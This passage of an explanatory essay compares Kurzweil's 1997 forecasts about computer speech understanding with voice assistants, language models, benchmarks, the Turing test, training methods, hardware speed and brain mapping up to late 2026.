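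Phones had not got much further by the date he gave. The iPhone 3GS of 2009, which Kurzweil cites in his review, took spoken commands to make calls and play music. In October 2011 Apple released Siri, which accepted requests in ordinary sentences. Amazon's Echo, a speaker with seven microphones that could pick up a request from across a room, followed in late 2014 and came closer to the idea of a computer in the surroundings.

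The Pew Research Center found in 2017 that 46 percent of American adults used a voice assistant, mostly on their phones. Only 8 percent used one on a stand-alone device such as the Echo. Speaking to a computer was common by then, about eight years after Kurzweil's date. But most exchanges were single requests for a song, a timer or the weather, and the assistant often lost the context if the user followed up.

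Longer conversations became practical after companies connected speech to large language models, neural networks trained on vast amounts of text. ChatGPT's first voice mode, which OpenAI released in 2023, was another chain of three programs. One transcribed the user's speech, the language model wrote a reply, and a third read it aloud. With GPT-4, users waited 5.4 seconds on average for an answer. GPT-4o, announced in May 2024, processed sound directly and answered in about a third of a second, roughly as fast as a person. By 2026 people could hold open-ended spoken conversations with ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Amazon's Alexa on phones and speakers that many of them already owned.

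The companies' headline figures make this kind of conversation look more common than they prove it to be. Totals for ChatGPT and Gemini combine people who speak with people who only type. Amazon said in 2025 that there were 600 million Alexa devices, but one household may own several and rarely talk to any of them. Google said the same year that spoken conversations with Gemini lasted five times as long as typed ones on average, but that doesn't show how many people have spoken ones.

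## Do machines now understand speech as HAL does, and did he foresee how?

The best voice systems of December 2026 can do most of what HAL does in conversation. Tone of voice was the clearest exception when researchers tested it closely in the middle of the year, and it may still be. Researchers have also tested several other parts of the ability separately. Kurzweil gave no year for understanding at HAL's level, and the systems were developed in a different way from the one he expected.

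### Ambiguous sentences

One of the chapter's examples is "Time flies like an arrow", which people take to mean that time passes quickly. The grammar also allows it to be an order to time flies the way an arrow would, or a claim that insects called time flies are fond of an arrow. Listeners reject those readings without noticing them because they know that time flies don't exist and that arrows don't time things, but a program that has only a grammar lacks this knowledge and can't reject them.

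Current chatbots can explain the sentence, but that is weak evidence of understanding, because it is an old textbook example and they trained on many explanations of it. New questions are a better test. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gives voice models spoken reasoning problems, such as counting the objects in a list or working out who is lying. In early December 2026, the top score on its *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* was 99.8 percent, and sixteen models scored above 95. An audio version of GPT-4o scored 54.3 percent.

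Until recently, good answers came slowly. In May 2026 OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 scored 96.6 percent when set to reason at length, but took 2.33 seconds to start speaking, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. At its quickest setting, it started after 1.12 seconds but scored 71.8 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Live, released on 2 December, starts after 0.39 seconds (McNeal, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live*) and scores 98.3 percent.

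These problems test logic more than ambiguity, so they are only indirect evidence of how well models understand sentences like Kurzweil's. But they show that a model can now reason from clear speech almost without error.

### Open-ended conversation

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing a machine by whether people could tell it from a person in conversation. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 rounds of this test by text. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at once, knowing one was a program, and then chose which one they thought was human. Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 percent of the time when it was instructed to play a particular kind of human character, and 36 percent of the time without that instruction. They picked ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time.

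According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, the researchers also ran a version with 15-minute chats. Bergen now thinks the test increasingly measures how humanlike a program seems, since GPT-4.5 won partly by making humanlike mistakes. The test is therefore poorly suited to HAL, because everyone aboard Discovery knows it is a computer. But a program that regularly lost track of the conversation could hardly have scored 73 percent.

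In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass a harder version of the Turing test by 2029. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules. Three judges each interview a computer and three people for two hours apiece. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human and rank as high for humanness as at least two of the three people. Jones and Bergen's result therefore doesn't settle the bet, which runs until the end of 2029. It was still open in October 2025, when forecasters answering Barnett's (2020) question on the prediction site Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, gave Kurzweil's side an 85 percent chance.

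Programs pass for human much less often when judges can hear them. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded 28 people talking to nine voice systems, usually for less than a minute, and asked 397 listeners whether the second speaker in each recording was a person. Listeners took the systems for human 7 to 31 percent of the time, depending on the system. They recognized real people as human 87 percent of the time in English and 70 percent in Chinese.

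People also rated the conversations in detail. The systems came close to human speakers in following the thread and remembering what had come before. They fell short on rhythm, stress and emotion, and rarely said "um". HAL, with its famously even voice, might have failed too. The result is still encouraging about understanding, though remembering something for a minute is easy and the systems date from 2025.

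### Interruptions and tone of voice

Older voice assistants waited for silence and then replied. Newer ones can listen while they speak, so a user can interrupt them (OpenAI, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*). Knowing which sounds call for a response is difficult. In tests with simulated callers, *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) found that an OpenAI model from February always responded to the caller but almost never ignored a cough or a remark to somebody else. An xAI model interrupted callers more than the other models tested.

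The leaderboard has a separate test of turn-taking, which covers pauses, interruptions and murmurs such as "mm-hmm". By December the best model had scored 98.9 percent, but it takes nearly nine seconds to start answering a reasoning question. Grok Voice 3.0, xAI's newer model, scored 97 percent and starts answering in under a second.

Current voice systems can fail to act on a speaker's tone. When Bowman turns against HAL near the end of the film, HAL remarks that Bowman is upset and suggests a stress pill. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) tested whether four commercial voice systems would act on emotion in a speaker's voice. In one scenario, the system played an emergency dispatcher calling back someone who insisted, while crying, that nothing was wrong. All four systems ended the call as routine in all five runs. In another, a frightened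 caller authorised a bank transfer of $8,400, and the systems approved it in 19 of 20 runs.

When the researchers played the same opening words and asked directly whether the speaker sounded distressed or frightened, three of the systems usually answered correctly. But they did not use that information when making a decision. Telling the systems not to rely on the words alone helped with the bank transfer, where three of the four then referred the frightened caller to staff in at least four of five runs. It made almost no difference with the emergency call.

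The test had few runs and used synthetic voices for the callers, though five human listeners heard the intended emotion every time. The systems tested predate GPT-Live-1 and Gemini 4 Live, so the newest models may do better. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), a broader test from July, also found uneven results on tone, along with failures on accents and noise that tests on clean speech had missed.

### Acting on a request

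"Open the pod bay doors" is easy to understand, and HAL refuses despite understanding it, so the scene doesn't test comprehension. Requests are hard for today's systems when they take several steps, each of which depends on hearing a detail correctly.

"Pod 3BA", another of the chapter's examples, is that kind of detail. A listener can't use common sense to work out whether the middle letter was B or D, but can check a list of the ship's pods or ask the speaker to repeat it. The same problem arises in customer-service systems with surnames, email addresses and order numbers, and Ray and colleagues instructed theirs to have callers spell these out.

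A test by the company Sierra had 278 tasks from retail, airlines and telecoms, such as exchanging an order or changing a flight. A system passed a task only if the business's records ended up correct. GPT-5, working in text and with time to reason, completed 85 percent. The voice systems completed 31 to 51 percent with clear speech, and 26 to 38 percent with background noise, varied accents and interruptions. Sierra reports that text models that answered without reasoning first completed only about 54 percent, so much of the gap came from the voice systems having to reply at once.

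In December, the best voice system on the leaderboard for version 2.0 of the test, Phonic 1.1, scored 82.8 percent. Gemini 4 Live scored 75 percent on the same leaderboard, though Google reports 79.6 percent. The two versions of the test aren't strictly comparable, but an OpenAI model from the original study scores only 38.8 percent on the new one, so the rise probably isn't due to an easier test. Between March and December, voice systems came close to what text systems could do at the start of the year.

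### From written rules to learned networks

Kurzweil expected researchers to codify knowledge of language layer by layer, from sounds up to meaning, and run it on faster machines. Later they would copy the design of the brain. Speech recognition had already started to move away from codified knowledge. In the 1970s many researchers wrote rules about sounds and grammar by hand, while a group at IBM under Frederick Jelinek estimated probabilities from recordings and text. Jelinek's approach won. By the 1990s a typical recogniser chose the words W that best explained a sound A by calculating

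$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_W \; P(A \mid W)\,P(W)$$

The first term measures how well the words fit the sound, and the second is the language model's estimate of how likely people are to say them. If "wreck a nice beach" fits the sound twice as well as "recognise speech", but people say "recognise speech" fifty times as often, the program scores "recognise speech" 25 times higher and prints it.

People still built much of the system around this formula, including a pronunciation dictionary. Around 2010 researchers began to replace the sound-matching part with deep neural networks, and a few years later they trained single networks to convert sound directly to text. OpenAI trained Whisper, which it released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of transcribed recordings.

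Whisper starts with the same kind of frequency measurements as the recognisers of the 1990s. A network uses them to calculate a probability for every possible next piece of text. Before training, these probabilities are nonsense. The training program compares them with the true transcript and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make the correct piece more likely. It repeats this over the whole collection of recordings. The trained network can cope with accents and silent letters, although nobody wrote rules for either.

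A large language model learns in much the same way from text alone. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

where p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next (strictly, each word or part of a word). A confident wrong guess costs a lot, and a confident right one costs almost nothing. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings.

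Many developers build a voice system by starting from a text model of this kind, attaching a network that turns sound into numbers the model can use, and training the combination on speech. Bartelds and colleagues cite research that attributes the neglect of tone to the model having learned language from text, which has no audible tone. They also cite other research which found that the sound network discards much of the vocal detail.

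### Why predicting words matters

Kurzweil pointed out that a vocabulary of 60,000 words allows 3.6 billion two-word sequences. Most of them are nonsense, so it helps a recogniser to predict the next word from the previous ones. After "open the pod bay", it can rate "doors" as more likely than other words and check whether the sound matches.

By the same arithmetic, there are 216 trillion possible three-word sequences, and no collection of text contains more than a tiny fraction of them. Counting was therefore never going to be enough, because a program that only counts has no direct evidence about a sequence missing from its text. A neural network gives similar words similar internal representations, so what it learns from "open the hatch" also affects its predictions after "open the airlock".

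Good prediction also requires something like understanding. An old follow-up to Kurzweil's sentence is "fruit flies like a banana". To predict "banana" there and "arrow" in Kurzweil's sentence, a model has to treat "flies" as an insect in the first and a verb in the second. The model learns this distinction without anyone labeling the two meanings, because doing so lowers its prediction error.

Current systems still use much of what the chapter describes. Kurzweil wrote about statistical models and neural nets, and about listeners guessing the next words before they hear them, which is very nearly how language models train. His "expert manager", a program that weighs the answers of competing modules, also has successors. Microsoft's 2016 recogniser combined the outputs of several networks. GPT-Live-1 passes harder questions to other models while it keeps the conversation going, though this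 is more like delegation than weighing rival answers.

Kurzweil did not foresee how the top layer, knowledge of meaning, would get into the machine. Douglas Lenat, another contributor to *HAL's Legacy*, had since 1984 been directing a project called Cyc, in which people entered common-sense facts by hand. Language models picked up far more of that knowledge as a by-product of predicting text.

### Hardware equal to the brain

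Kurzweil put the brain at 10<sup>14</sup> connections, each making 200 calculations a second, or 2×10<sup>16</sup> in all. He put the machines of 1997 at 2×10<sup>9</sup>. The gap is a factor of ten million, and since

$$\log_2(10^7) \approx 23.3$$

closing it takes about 23 doublings. The date then depends on how long a doubling takes.

| Time per doubling | Years needed | Date reached, from 1997 |
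|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 35 | 2032 |
| 12 months | 23 | 2020 |
| 9 months | 17 | 2014 |

His "around 2020" therefore requires a doubling every year, rather than every 18 months, the rate he gave for Moore's law. In his 2010 review, Kurzweil argued that the computing power a dollar buys has grown "doubly exponentially" for 110 years, meaning that the doubling time gets shorter. That could justify the earlier date, but it also gives a forecaster a lot of freedom, because a modest change in the assumed rate moves the date by a decade or more.

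Supercomputers reached Kurzweil's figure early. IBM's Sequoia came close in 2012, at 1.6×10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second, and China's Tianhe-2 passed it the next year. But the fastest supercomputer of 1997 could already do about 10<sup>12</sup>, so his starting point was clearly a much smaller machine, and a single chip is the fairer comparison. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, could do about 1.2×10<sup>15</sup> of the simplest operations it supports, a sixteenth of the target. Its B200, a leading AI chip of 2025, does about 10<sup>16</sup>, and Nvidia rates Rubin, the 2026 successor, at 5×10<sup>16</sup>. By that measure, his forecast was about six years too early.

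However, the AI chips' figures are for arithmetic on 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values, while the supercomputers' are for 64-bit numbers. A B200 does only about 4×10<sup>13</sup> operations a second on 64-bit numbers. Nobody knows which kind of operation, if either, corresponds to what a brain connection does in one of Kurzweil's "calculations". A 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith for the funder Open Philanthropy gave a plausible range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second for matching the brain's abilities, so computers could have passed the required speed at almost any time in the past two decades.

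Despite its speed, Sequoia understood no more English than an office PC. Language models needed computing power mainly for training, which the forecast left out. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2×10<sup>25</sup> operations. A machine running at the speed Kurzweil estimated for the brain would need about 32 years to do that, so OpenAI used thousands of chips at once.

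### Mapping the brain

Kurzweil allowed until 2050 for a map of the brain's circuitry, and the work is still at an early stage. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. In 2025 another group mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse brain containing about 520 million connections. By Kurzweil's count, a human brain has roughly 190,000 times as many connections as that piece of mouse brain.

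In 2010 Kurzweil wrote that the amount of data on the brain was doubling every year. If the largest brain map also doubled in size every year from 2025, it would cover a whole human brain around 2043, before his deadline. But researchers make these maps by cutting dead tissue into thin slices and photographing them under electron microscopes, and mapping a whole human brain this way would be an enormous job even with faster equipment. Developers built language models without needing a map of the brain, using the general idea of networks of simple connected units, which dates from the 1940s.
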